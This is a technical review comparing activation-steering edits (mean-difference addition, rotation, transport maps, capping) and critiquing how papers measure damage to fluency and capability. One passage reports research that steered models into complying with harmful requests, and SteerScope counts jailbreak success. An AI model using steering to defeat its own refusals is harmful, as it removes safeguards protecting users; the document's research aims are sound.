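# Do alternatives to mean-difference steering damage a language model's output less? The comparative evidence

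## Mean-difference steering and the alternatives to it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or less often, write less toxic text and keep to a persona. The most common version adds one fixed vector to the activations. Adding a small multiple of the vector can shift the behavior and leave the rest of the text mostly unchanged, but a large multiple also makes the text less fluent and the answers worse. Several groups have proposed other edits that should produce the same shift with less damage.

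To see where such an edit goes, it helps to know what a transformer, the usual kind of language model, does with a sentence. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, uses 1,600 numbers per token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it in two steps:

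$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h'))$$

Attn, the attention step, brings in information from the other tokens. MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Norm rescales a vector to a standard length before either step uses it. The vector $h$ for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. The residual stream is the running sum of everything the layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector added at a middle layer stays in the sum and reaches every later layer.

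### Adding a difference of means

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced the first version of the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the residual stream while the model answered a different prompt. A single pair gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al. 2024 after its conference version). Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and the other with the letter of the answer that does not. The researchers recorded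 the activation at that letter. Because the two prompts differ in a single token, the subtraction cancels most of what is unrelated to the behavior.

In general form, mean-difference addition takes two sets of texts, averages the activations of each at one layer, and applies

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ is the mean activation with the behavior, $\mu_-$ the mean without it, and $\alpha$ the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. When Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B whether people should eat only dessert, the model agreed warmly with the sycophancy vector added at strength 2, and recommended a balanced diet at strength −2. They chose the layer by trying all of them at strengths of 1 and −1; in the 7B model the effect peaked around layer 13. The literature calls the method DiffMean, DiM or CAA, and the direction in which the difference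 points is the steering direction.

The same steering strength means something different in each of these three papers because they scale the vector differently. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) adds the raw difference of means, so a strength of 1 moves every activation by the full difference. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) first shrinks the difference to length 1. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) scales its vector by the average length of the activations at the layer.

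### What the damage looks like

A model steered too strongly may repeat a phrase, drift off the question, slip into a strange register or score lower on tests unrelated to the steered behavior. When Panickssery and colleagues moved from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, they tried a wide range of strengths and found that the larger ones degraded the text, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers. They then restricted the range. To check general ability, they used ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Steering had no significant effect on the results, which suggests that moderate strengths do little damage to general ability but isn't evidence about the larger strengths they had excluded.

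Turner and colleagues measured the damage at one tuned setting. They steered OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, away from toxic text on 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke it. The toxicity score fell by about a sixth, from 0.134 to 0.112. Disfluency, measured as perplexity (which is higher when a language model finds the text less probable), rose by more than half, from 8.9 to 13.8, and the relevance of the continuation to its prompt fell from 0.369 to 0.329. On Llama 3 8B, the same method raised disfluency much less (6.3 to 6.7) but also reduced toxicity less (0.114 to 0.108), so the smaller loss of fluency may simply reflect a weaker steering effect.

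Lu and colleagues added a vector that points away from the model's default assistant persona. Adding a little of it made the model more likely to take on the role described in its instructions, while adding more often produced a mystical, theatrical style, whatever the role.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why adding a vector damages a model's output, each with its own replacement for addition. All three are plausible, but they remain hypotheses until someone compares the methods at the same amount of behavior change.

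### Rotation and the length of an activation

One explanation blames length. Write $s$ for the steering direction scaled to length 1, $r$ for the norm (the length) of an activation $h$, and $c$ for the cosine of the angle between the two. Adding $\alpha s$ changes the angle, which is the point of the exercise, but it also changes the norm from $r$ to $\sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r c + \alpha^2}$. How much of each happens depends on the token. Take $\alpha = 10$ and an activation at right angles to $s$. If its norm is 20, addition stretches it to 22.4 and brings the cosine to 0.45. If its norm is 5, the same addition more than doubles the length, to 11.2, and brings the cosine to 0.89. (Addition does not always lengthen, either. An activation that points away from $s$ becomes shorter as long as $\alpha$ stays below $-2rc$.)

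Rotation removes the change of length:

$$h \leftarrow r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;v\right)$$

Here $v$ is the unit vector along the component of $h$ perpendicular to $s$, and $\gamma$ is the target cosine between the activation and $s$. The method rotates the activation toward the steering direction until it reaches the chosen angle, without changing its length.

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) instead rotates activations within a fixed plane, spanned by the steering direction and one other axis, and leaves everything outside that plane unchanged. Vu and Nguyen give two reasons for using rotation. First, activation norms grow from layer to layer, so a coefficient that suits one layer is wrong for another, whereas the same angle works across layers. Second, recent models apply RMSNorm before each attention and MLP step, which discards the length of the input, so those steps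 must work with its direction.

If Norm removes the extra length, that length cannot do much harm inside the next step. But it survives in the residual stream, where it makes the contributions of later layers relatively smaller. Whether that hurts is an empirical question. Aparin and Gaintseva report settings in which a somewhat longer activation gave more fluent text than one whose length was strictly preserved.

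Published rotation methods also tend to include a gate, a rule that decides which activations to rotate. Vu and Nguyen's adaptive variant rotates only activations that already point to the positive side of the steering direction. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), Spherical Steering (You and colleagues, 2026) rotates an activation only when it leans far enough toward the opposite of the wanted behavior. If such a method performs better than plain addition, the improvement may come from the rotation or from the gate.

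### Transport maps and the shape of the cloud

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. Adding the mean difference shifts the activations from toxic texts until their mean matches that of the activations from harmless texts, but it keeps the shape of their distribution. They argue that if the two distributions have different shapes, some shifted activations land where the model never puts them by itself, and later layers have to work with input unlike anything in training. They show that in Gemma 2 2B, individual coordinates do spread differently on toxic and non-toxic sentences.

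A single coordinate illustrates the problem. Suppose the source values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target values have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. A source value of 2 is high but not unusual, at two standard deviations above the source mean. Adding the difference in means moves it to 4, which is four standard deviations above the target mean. A map that also shrinks the spread moves it to 3, which is still two standard deviations above the target mean.

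Affine matching does this for all coordinates together:

$$h \leftarrow \mu_+ + A\,(h - \mu_-), \qquad A = \Sigma_-^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_-^{1/2}\,\Sigma_+\,\Sigma_-^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_-^{-1/2}$$

$\Sigma_-$ and $\Sigma_+$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets, which record how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The map gives the source activations the mean and covariance of the target. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives it as the smallest change, in squared distance, that matches both. The derivation assumes that the covariance matrices have full rank, which is hard to meet in practice. For activations of 4,096 numbers, each matrix has over eight million distinct entries, too many to determine from a few hundred example texts with one activation each.

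Rodríguez and colleagues get around that by treating every coordinate separately. Their map, Linear-AcT, is

$$a \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,(\omega a + \beta)$$

for each coordinate $a$, which stretches or shrinks the coordinate and then shifts it. To fit $\omega$ and $\beta$, one sorts the source values and the target values, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on upward, and runs a least-squares line through the pairs. (This gives $\omega = \sum \tilde a\tilde b / \sum \tilde a^2$ for values with their means subtracted. The closed form in the paper has $\sum \tilde b^2$ below the line, which does not minimize the error that the paper defines.) The strength $\lambda$ runs from 0, no edit, to 1, the full map. When the aim is to suppress a concept, the method also leaves alone any value outside the range of the fitting data. The price of all this economy is that the map ignores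 how coordinates vary together, so each coordinate can look normal while the whole vector does not.

A cloud may also consist of several clumps. Toxic comments include threats, insults and obscenity, and nothing guarantees that one push suits them all. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, sort the activations of each set into clusters, work out which source clusters should go to which target clusters at the least total cost, and then apply

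$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \sum_i w_i(h)\,D_i$$

$D_i$ is the displacement from source cluster $i$ to the average of the target clusters it goes to. The weights $w_i(h)$ favor the clusters nearest to $h$, so each activation moves mainly by the displacements of nearby clusters. The evidence that activations form clusters comes from harmful instructions, whose last-token activations fall into coherent groups. Makarov points out that toxicity, one of the behaviors on which Abdullaev and colleagues tested the method, is a different setting.

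Singh and colleagues also proved that, among affine maps that match the means, plain translation moves the activations least. Its average squared displacement is the squared distance between the means, and matching the covariance too adds a term that is zero only when the covariances are equal. This suggests a rival to the argument about shape. Addition should do less damage if damage grows with the distance an activation moves, whereas the map that also matches the covariance should do less if damage comes from activations ending up in unusual places.

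### Capping and needless edits

Addition also edits tokens that needed no edit. In an early form of this criticism, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that the method ignores how much of the behavior the model already shows in a given context, so the strength alone does not determine how much it shows afterwards. Makarov applies the criticism to individual tokens, which all get the same push whether or not they carry the concept.

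Capping edits only what has crossed a line:

$$h \leftarrow h + \max\left(0,\ \tau - \langle h, s\rangle\right)s$$

The product $\langle h, s\rangle$ is the component of the activation along the steering direction. If it has dropped below the threshold $\tau$, the edit lifts it back to $\tau$ and no further; otherwise nothing happens. Suppose the threshold is 8 and two tokens have components 2 and 9. Capping gives 8 and 9. Addition with enough strength to rescue the first token gives 8 and 15. (The formula sets a floor. Reverse the sign of the direction and the same rule is a ceiling, hence the name.)

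Lu and colleagues introduced capping to keep models from drifting out of their assistant persona. Their direction runs from the average activation under role-play to the average activation of the default assistant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that they set the floor at the 25th percentile of the components in a calibration set, which they chose for the best balance of safety and capability. A quarter of the calibration values therefore fall below the floor, so capping at this setting is selective but not rare.

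Capping is also more limited than addition. Capping with such a threshold returns an activation to its usual range and cannot push a behavior beyond that range. Inducing a behavior that the model hardly ever shows would require a threshold outside the usual range. Nearly every token would then need an edit, and the supposed advantage would shrink.

### How the families overlap

The alternatives are more similar to addition than their names suggest. Each becomes addition, or something close to it, under a precise condition.

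| Family | What sets the strength | Relation to mean-difference addition |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | target cosine $\gamma$, or an angle | addition with a separate $\alpha$ for each token, then a rescaling to the old norm |
| Affine matching | nothing in the original; a $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 if one interpolates | identical when the two covariances are equal |
| Per-coordinate transport | $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 | identical when every coordinate has the same spread in both sets |
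| Clustered transport | $\alpha$ | identical with a single cluster |
| Capping | threshold $\tau$ | addition along $s$ by exactly the shortfall, and no edit above the threshold |

An optimal transport map carries one distribution onto another with the least total displacement. Between two Gaussian distributions (bell-shaped clouds), that map is the affine formula above. When their covariances are equal, the matrix $A$ becomes the identity and only the shift by $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ remains, so addition is the optimal transport map for Gaussian clouds that differ only in position. The claim that transport does less damage than addition therefore assumes that, for the particular model and behavior, the two clouds differ enough in shape or in their clusters to affect the text.

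## Making two steering methods comparable

Papers on addition already scale their vectors differently, and across methods the strength settings measure different kinds of things. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares three edits and writes the strength of each as $\alpha$, but running all three at $\alpha = 1$ would apply unrelated amounts of steering. In plain addition, $\alpha = 1$ shifts every activation by the average gap between aligned and misaligned responses along the steering direction. The second edit changes only activations below a boundary on that direction and places them $\alpha$ standard deviations beyond the average aligned response, so even $\alpha = 0$ moves all of them up to that average. The third edit reflects the activations below the boundary to the other side, fully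 at $\alpha = 1$ and not at all at $\alpha = 0$.

Setting a method's parameter to zero does not always switch the method off. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that a rotation with a target cosine of zero still changes the activation, because it removes any component the activation had along the steering direction.

Useful strength ranges differ just as much. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 23 methods through a common set of tests called SteerScope. On the same 2-billion-parameter model, they tried strengths from 0.2 to 5 for mean-difference addition, 0.04 to 1 for a rotation, and 5 to 500 for a method that moves the activation along a curved path in many small steps.

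Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, offers a partial repair. He divides the length of the added vector by the average norm of the residual stream at that layer:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{\text{average } \lVert h \rVert}$$

An $\eta$ of 0.2 means the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. This lets us compare additions across layers and models. It doesn't help much with a rotation, which moves each activation by a different distance, or with a threshold edit, which leaves many activations unchanged.

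### Addition and rotation at the same angle

Addition and rotation toward the steering direction do have common ground, because both keep an activation within the plane that contains it and the direction. Take the symbols of the previous section: $r$ for the norm, $c$ for the cosine with the unit steering direction $s$, and $v$ for the unit vector along the perpendicular part. Then

$$h = r\left(c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;v\right)$$

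and adding $\alpha s$ changes only the part along $s$:

$$h + \alpha s = (rc + \alpha)\,s + r\sqrt{1-c^2}\;v$$

The new vector has cosine $\gamma$ with $s$ when its two parts stand in the ratio $\gamma$ to $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. The strength that achieves this is

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\; r\sqrt{1-c^2} \;-\; rc$$

Aparin and Gaintseva derive this formula and use it to give every token its own strength. The change in length follows from the same picture. The perpendicular part keeps its length, $r\sqrt{1-c^2}$, and has to make up a fraction $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ of the new vector. Therefore

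$$\frac{\lVert h + \alpha s\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

For an activation that starts at right angles to the steering direction ($c = 0$) and has norm 20, the two formulas give these values:

| Target cosine $\gamma$ | Strength $\alpha$ needed | Norm after addition | Norm after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 1.05 times the old | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 1.15 times the old | unchanged |
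| 0.7 | 19.6 | 1.40 times the old | unchanged |
| 0.9 | 41.3 | 2.29 times the old | unchanged |

At a cosine of 0.3, then, matched addition and rotation are nearly the same edit. If a study finds a large difference in damage between addition and rotation at such a mild setting, length is an unlikely cause, and one should look for another, such as a gate or a different layer. Only at high target cosines do the two edits separate clearly. (This holds for activations that start near a right angle to the direction. One that starts at a cosine of −0.6 and ends at 0.3 keeps only 84% of its length.)

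Ordinary addition, though, uses the same strength for every token, so it turns short activations further than long ones. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the activation norms of generated tokens three quarters of the way through the layers and found a standard deviation of 12.5% of the mean in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 21.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Suppose that three activations with norms of 16, 20 and 24 are perpendicular to the steering direction. Steering with $\alpha = 11.5$ brings their cosines with that direction to 0.58, 0.5 and 0.43, respectively.

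To compare ordinary addition with rotation, Aparin and Gaintseva search for the single $\alpha$ whose average cosine over the test activations equals the target. The averages then match, but individual cosines still vary widely under addition, while rotation gives every token the target cosine. The two methods therefore differ in both the length and the evenness of the edit. The paper's per-token version of addition keeps the evenness fixed, so comparing it with rotation shows the effect of length alone.

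### What to hold equal

Researchers comparing two steering methods need a rule for choosing each method's operating point, the steering strength at which they evaluate it. They use several such rules, and the choice of rule can determine which method appears to damage the output less.

Many papers compare methods at the settings where each scores best. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) steered models to comply with harmful requests by applying a rotation only at certain layers. They then tested general accuracy for this and other methods at the angle where each had its highest success rate. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, one classifier put that rate at 74% for their method, 39% for the adaptive version of Angular Steering and 13% for the standard version. A method that succeeds 13% of the time may leave accuracy intact simply because it hardly steers the model. Comparing methods at their best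 scores therefore makes weak methods look harmless and penalizes strong ones for producing more of the target behavior.

Herbster and colleagues limit the problem by setting a minimum level of coherence. They take the highest score on the wanted trait among settings that keep at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered, well-behaved model. This makes coherence roughly equal across methods but doesn't limit other kinds of damage. In their experiments, plain addition met the minimum, but its scores still fell on all three capability benchmarks.

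Someone choosing a method usually wants to know how much damage each does for the same change in behavior. To measure this, one raises each method's strength until the behavior reaches a fixed level, then compares the side effects. This works only at levels both methods can reach, and it works badly near the maximum score, because if both methods score 98%, one may be far past the strength it needed. The behavior score must also measure what the user cares about. Raj chose his settings by their effect on multiple-choice answers, then had a language model rate open-ended answers for hallucination from 0 to 4. The unsteered rating was 1.86, and it rose to about 2.08 whichever way he steered. Two methods with the same multiple-choice score could therefore behave quite differently in conversation.

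One can also hold the damage constant and compare how much each method changes behavior. Raj allows a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on a set of benchmarks and looks for the largest behavior change within that limit. This comparison is more natural for a user who knows how much loss is tolerable.

Comparing methods at equal angles, as in the derivation above, isolates the effect of length and so tests one explanation of why addition does damage. It is a weaker way to choose a method, because it assumes that equal angles produce equal behavior. It is also of little use for transport maps, which aren't designed to produce a particular angle.

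Even at the same angle, two methods can change an activation by different amounts. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) sets several rotation methods to the same angle, from 0° to 180°. For some of them, the angle determines the cosine between the whole activation and the steering direction, but for Angular Steering it determines only the direction of the part of the activation that lies in that method's two-dimensional plane. If that part has 30% of the activation's length, then at 60° Angular Steering reaches a cosine of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while the methods that set the cosine directly reach 0.5.

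A further possibility is to equalize the shift in the model's output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities without steering, $p$, and with steering, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. Researchers have mostly used it to set the strength of a single method. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) scales an added vector so that the divergence stays under a bound. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes a rule called Dynamic Activation Composition, which sets the strength at each token to the divergence that a fixed trial push would cause, up to a maximum.

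Raj gave random directions the same average divergence as his steering vectors, to within 10%, on prompts about other behaviors. The random directions hardly changed the target behavior, which rules out the possibility that any equally large disturbance would have worked as well. Matching divergence has two faults as a way to compare gentle methods. It gives a harmless change of wording the same weight as a wrong digit in a sum. It also favors gated methods if divergence is measured on unrelated prompts, because an edit that rarely fires on those prompts could be made extremely strong before it reached the divergence limit.

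Comparing methods by their whole trade-off curves avoids having to pick one operating point. Yang and colleagues ran most methods at 14 strengths and plotted the average of eleven damage measures against how clearly the text expressed the wanted concept. If one curve lies below another throughout, its method does less damage at every level of behavior that both reach. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much of the behavior the user needs. This approach requires a full set of tests at each strength, and methods with no strength setting, such as a fixed prompt, still appear as single points. The best evidence for choosing a method is how much damage each one does at equal behavior change, which can be read off these curves. Comparing methods at a matched angle is better suited to finding out why the curves differ.

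### Differences that a matching rule does not remove

Two methods can reach the same behavior score and still differ in more than the edit under study. They may use different steering directions, for instance. Aparin and Gaintseva compute one mean-difference direction from 256 pairs of texts for each model and dataset, and use it for all their edits. Herbster and colleagues also share one direction, which they take from a classifier and which lies close to the mean difference. Several of the methods in SteerScope, by contrast, all add a vector and differ only in how they find it. A gap between two of those says something about directions and nothing about addition as an edit. (Forcing every method onto the mean difference has a cost of its own, since some methods come with a direction designed for them. The result then describes the edit and not the method as published.)

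The number of layers matters at least as much. PSR, one of the methods in SteerScope, learns a direction together with a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. Yang and colleagues ran it at every layer and at a single layer. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the all-layer version raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2 and lowered fluency by 0.07 points, while the single-layer version raised the concept score by 0.78 and lowered fluency by 0.38. Someone comparing a many-layer method with single-layer addition could easily attribute a difference of this size to the method when it came from the number of layers. Dang and Ngo's result is similarly ambiguous, because their method rotates activations only at layers where the average harmful and average harmless activations point opposite ways along the steering direction, whereas the Angular Steering baselines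 edit layers without that selection.

Using the same layer for every method is fairer, but that layer may still suit one model or method better than another. Yang and colleagues use layer 20 for all single-layer methods because three of the trained methods had used it in training. That layer is 77% of the way through the smaller Gemma model and 48% of the way through the larger one. Raj searched for the best layer separately and found it between 35% and 52% of the depth in three models, but between 63% and 70% in Qwen2.5 7B.

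Unequal tuning is harder to spot. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* sweeps its rotations over the full range of angles and addition over whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10. How strongly those coefficients steer depends on the norm of the activations, which varies by layer. Suppose the added vector has length 1. If activations have norm 100, a coefficient of 10 brings a perpendicular activation to a cosine of only 0.1 with the vector, so the sweep tests only weak addition. If activations have norm 5, most of the same range is far too strong. SteerScope tries 14 strengths for its rotation method, Spherical Steering, but holds two of that method's other settings fixed. Readers should check that the baseline was tuned as thoroughly as the new method.

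The last of these problems is choosing the strength on the same data used to report the results. Yang and colleagues did this when they needed a single strength per method, and they acknowledge that it makes their results somewhat optimistic. Raj instead selected settings on one set of questions and tested them unchanged on another. The average behavior change barely moved, from 0.125 to 0.124, but many settings no longer met the capability limits. Of 24 settings that had passed the 1-point limit, only 9 passed it again with the behavior change intact. At 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Sample size explains part of this, because Raj requires the pessimistic end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. But the results suggest that a claim of low damage needs fresh test data more than a claim of successful steering does.

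### What the damage measures miss

Perplexity is the most common measure of damage to the text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that a model gives to each token after the ones before it. Papers apply the formula to two quite different kinds of text, and the results are not interchangeable.

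One kind of text that can be scored is the steered model's own output. Low perplexity should mean fluent writing, but text stuck in a loop also has low perplexity, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. Suppose a normal answer contains 100 tokens, each with probability 0.2. Its perplexity is 5. A broken answer starts with 20 such tokens and then repeats itself for 80 more, each with probability 0.95. Its perplexity is about 1.4, a far better score. The result also depends on which model scores the text. Herbster and colleagues use the unsteered model under a well-behaved system prompt and report the logarithm of perplexity, called cross-entropy. This measures how natural the text is for the original model, so it also gives a worse score to a successful change of style if the original model would seldom have written that way.

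The other kind is fixed text written by people. Aparin and Gaintseva take 200 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measure how well the model predicts them while steering is on. The model writes nothing in this test, so repetitive output can't improve the score. But some of the worsening in the score may be the intended effect of steering, since a model steered toward enthusiastic reviews should assign a lower probability to an encyclopedia article. A model can also predict the next word of a sound passage quite well and still go wrong over a long answer of its own, where each mistake becomes part of the context for what follows.

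Counting repetition catches loops. Dang and Ngo count repeated sequences of four tokens and also measure how far a compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks most. Random words would score very well on both measures. Dang and Ngo also check for characters from foreign scripts, which catches one common form of such noise. In conversations, repetition also needs to be compared with an unsteered baseline. Herbster and colleagues counted the sentences that resemble one from an earlier turn and found that their share grows as a conversation goes on, even without steering.

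A multiple-choice test such as MMLU gives an objective score, often without the model having to generate any text. The researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers and counts the question as correct if the right answer has the highest. Aparin and Gaintseva do this with 300 MMLU questions. Such a test can show that the model has kept its knowledge, but a model may choose the right letter and still be unable to finish a paragraph. The result also depends on which tokens the method edits. If steering starts only with the first generated token, it may not affect probabilities measured at the end of the prompt.

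Raj's experiment shows that multiple-choice tests can miss substantial losses on other tasks. He took the settings that had passed a 3-point limit on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and tried them on other tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. Perplexity on WikiText-2, another collection of Wikipedia text, rose by 6.6%. The mathematics result is noisy, since each model answered only 64 questions per setting and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, but the average still suggests a loss.

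Free-form tasks are closer to real use, but some answers never end. Raj raised the length limit for these. Where that failed, he removed the prompt's whole set of answers, steered each way and unsteered, before the judge saw them. He removed 12 of 288 sets, all from Llama 3.1. That is a small number, and he reports it, but the removed sets include the unfinished answers, in which the model may have broken down.

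Safety tests can reward broken text. Dang and Ngo's refusal score looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Gibberish contains none, so it would count as a loss of refusal, which is one reason to use other classifiers as well, as they do. SteerScope has the reverse problem when it counts fewer successful jailbreaks as an improvement, because a model that answers harmful requests with nonsense probably scores as safer. The same model refuses fewer harmless requests, which SteerScope also counts as a gain. Yang and colleagues found that a ranking of methods by false refusals agreed weakly, or even negatively, with most of their other rankings. They don't establish that broken text is the cause, but it would have this effect.

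SteerScope expresses each of its eleven damage measures as a loss relative to the measure's full range and weights them equally, so a composite score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. Gains count as negative losses, so an apparent gain in safety can hide part of a real loss in mathematics.

### The AxBench score and its judge

Many recent comparisons use a score from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) that tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model reads each answer and gives it three marks from 0 to 2: $C$ for how clearly the concept appears, $I$ for how well the answer relates to the instruction, and $F$ for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

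$$O = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{I} + \dfrac{1}{F}}$$

with $O = 0$ if any mark is 0. An answer with marks 2, 1 and 2 scores $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$.

A low mark lowers the harmonic mean more than it would an ordinary average, so a high concept mark can't make up for unreadable text. But the harmonic mean can also give the same score to a method that fails to steer and one that wrecks the text. A perfectly fluent answer without the concept (0, 2, 2) scores 0, and so does an incomprehensible one full of the concept (2, 2, 0). Anyone using this score to judge how much a method damages the output therefore needs the three marks separately.

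The overall score also can't be reconstructed from the averages of the three marks, because the benchmark calculates a score for each answer and then averages those scores. Suppose two methods both get 2 for fluency and 2 for relevance on every answer. One gets 2 for the concept on half its answers and 0 on the other half, while the other gets 1 on every answer. Both average 1 for the concept, but the first scores 1.0 overall and the second scores 1.5. A method that applies the same dose to every input can therefore score higher overall without being any more fluent or relevant.

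The judge's instructions also don't cover whether an answer is true. The judge must ignore grammar and coherence when it marks the concept, consider only the topic when it marks relevance, and consider only the quality of the language when it marks fluency. A fluent, false answer on the right topic that mentions the concept can therefore score 2 on all three. SteerScope's judge also sees at most 128 tokens per answer, so its marks wouldn't reflect a slow decline over several pages.

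The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with each other, which is not very well. According to Yang and colleagues, who use the same prompts and the same judge, AxBench had five people rate 30 steered texts each, produced by six methods at one layer of one model, Gemma 2 9B. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the human raters and 0.57 among the human raters, which means that one person's ratings account for about a third of the variation in another's.

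A large test can tolerate random disagreement of this kind. SteerScope scores 5,000 answers for each method and strength, so chance errors largely cancel in the average. But if the judge were consistently too lenient toward the kind of awkwardness that one method tends to produce, that bias would remain in the average, and more answers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Thirty texts per person are too few to rule out such a bias for every method, and nobody has shown that the agreement carries over to other models or to edits outside the original six methods.

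### Six protocols side by side

The table below shows how six papers measured damage and what they compared it against. The first, by Panickssery and colleagues, is an example of the early practice of comparing one method with the unsteered model. "Ablation" means removing the entire component along the steering direction. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are tests of open-ended answers.

| Paper | Models | Layers | Operating point | Damage measures | Baselines |
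|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 | one, after trying all | a range that excluded strengths with visibly worse text | ratings by GPT-4 and people; MMLU | unsteered model |
| Aparin and Gaintseva | seven, from 1B to 70B | one, at 75% of the depth | equal cosine, per token or on average | perplexity on fixed text; MMLU from probabilities | six related edits along one direction |
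| Dang and Ngo | eight, from 1B to 9B | only those where the two class averages have opposite signs | angle with the highest attack success | perplexity, repetition, stray scripts, compression; five short benchmarks | addition, ablation, two versions of Angular Steering |
| Herbster and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.6 27B | one, after a sweep | best trait score with at least 90% of baseline coherence | judged coherence, cross-entropy, repetition; MMLU, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | addition; unsteered model with a good and a malicious prompt |
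| Raj | four, of 7B to 8B | one per behavior, chosen on validation data | largest behavior change within a loss of 1, 3 or 5 points | three multiple-choice tests, then GSM8K and perplexity on fixed text | random directions, directions from shuffled labels, directions with equal KL divergence |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | layer 20 for single-layer methods | all strengths; the best AxBench score where one is needed | eleven measures and their average | 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning |

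No two of these papers choose the operating point in the same way, and they also differ in how the model picks its words. Dang and Ngo always take the most probable token, which makes loops more likely. Aparin and Gaintseva sample at a temperature of 0.7, and Yang and colleagues at 1.0. A higher temperature lets less probable tokens through more often. The same edit on the same model could therefore show more repetition in one study and more odd wording in another. Damage figures can be compared within an experiment, but a smaller figure for rotation in one paper than for addition in another doesn't show that rotation is gentler.

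## Rotation and norm preservation against addition

If addition damages output by changing the length of activations, a rotation that produces the same behavior should damage it less. Angular Steering, Selective Steering and Spherical Steering all rest on this argument. But each method also differs from addition in some other way, such as which tokens or layers it edits, so a good result doesn't by itself show that preserving the norm helps.

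Householder pseudo-rotation, from 2024, kept the norm fixed before these methods did. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) describes how the pseudo-rotation method learns a boundary between wanted and unwanted activations and trains a small module to predict how far to turn each one. The newer methods need no training, only averages over example texts and a few settings.

### Angular Steering

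Vu and Nguyen build their rotation in four steps:

1. Run the model on texts with and without the behavior, record the activations just after each normalization step, and take the difference of means at every such point.
2. Keep the difference that is most similar to all the others, and scale it to length 1. Call it $b_1$.
3. Find the axis along which the differences vary most from layer to layer (their first principal component), remove whatever part of it lies along $b_1$, and scale the rest to length 1. Call it $b_2$.
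4. While the model writes, take the part of each activation that lies in the plane of $b_1$ and $b_2$, and replace it with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle $\theta$.

With $Ph$ for the part of $h$ in the plane, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h - Ph + \lVert Ph\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

The adaptive variant applies this only when $h$ has a positive component along $b_1$.

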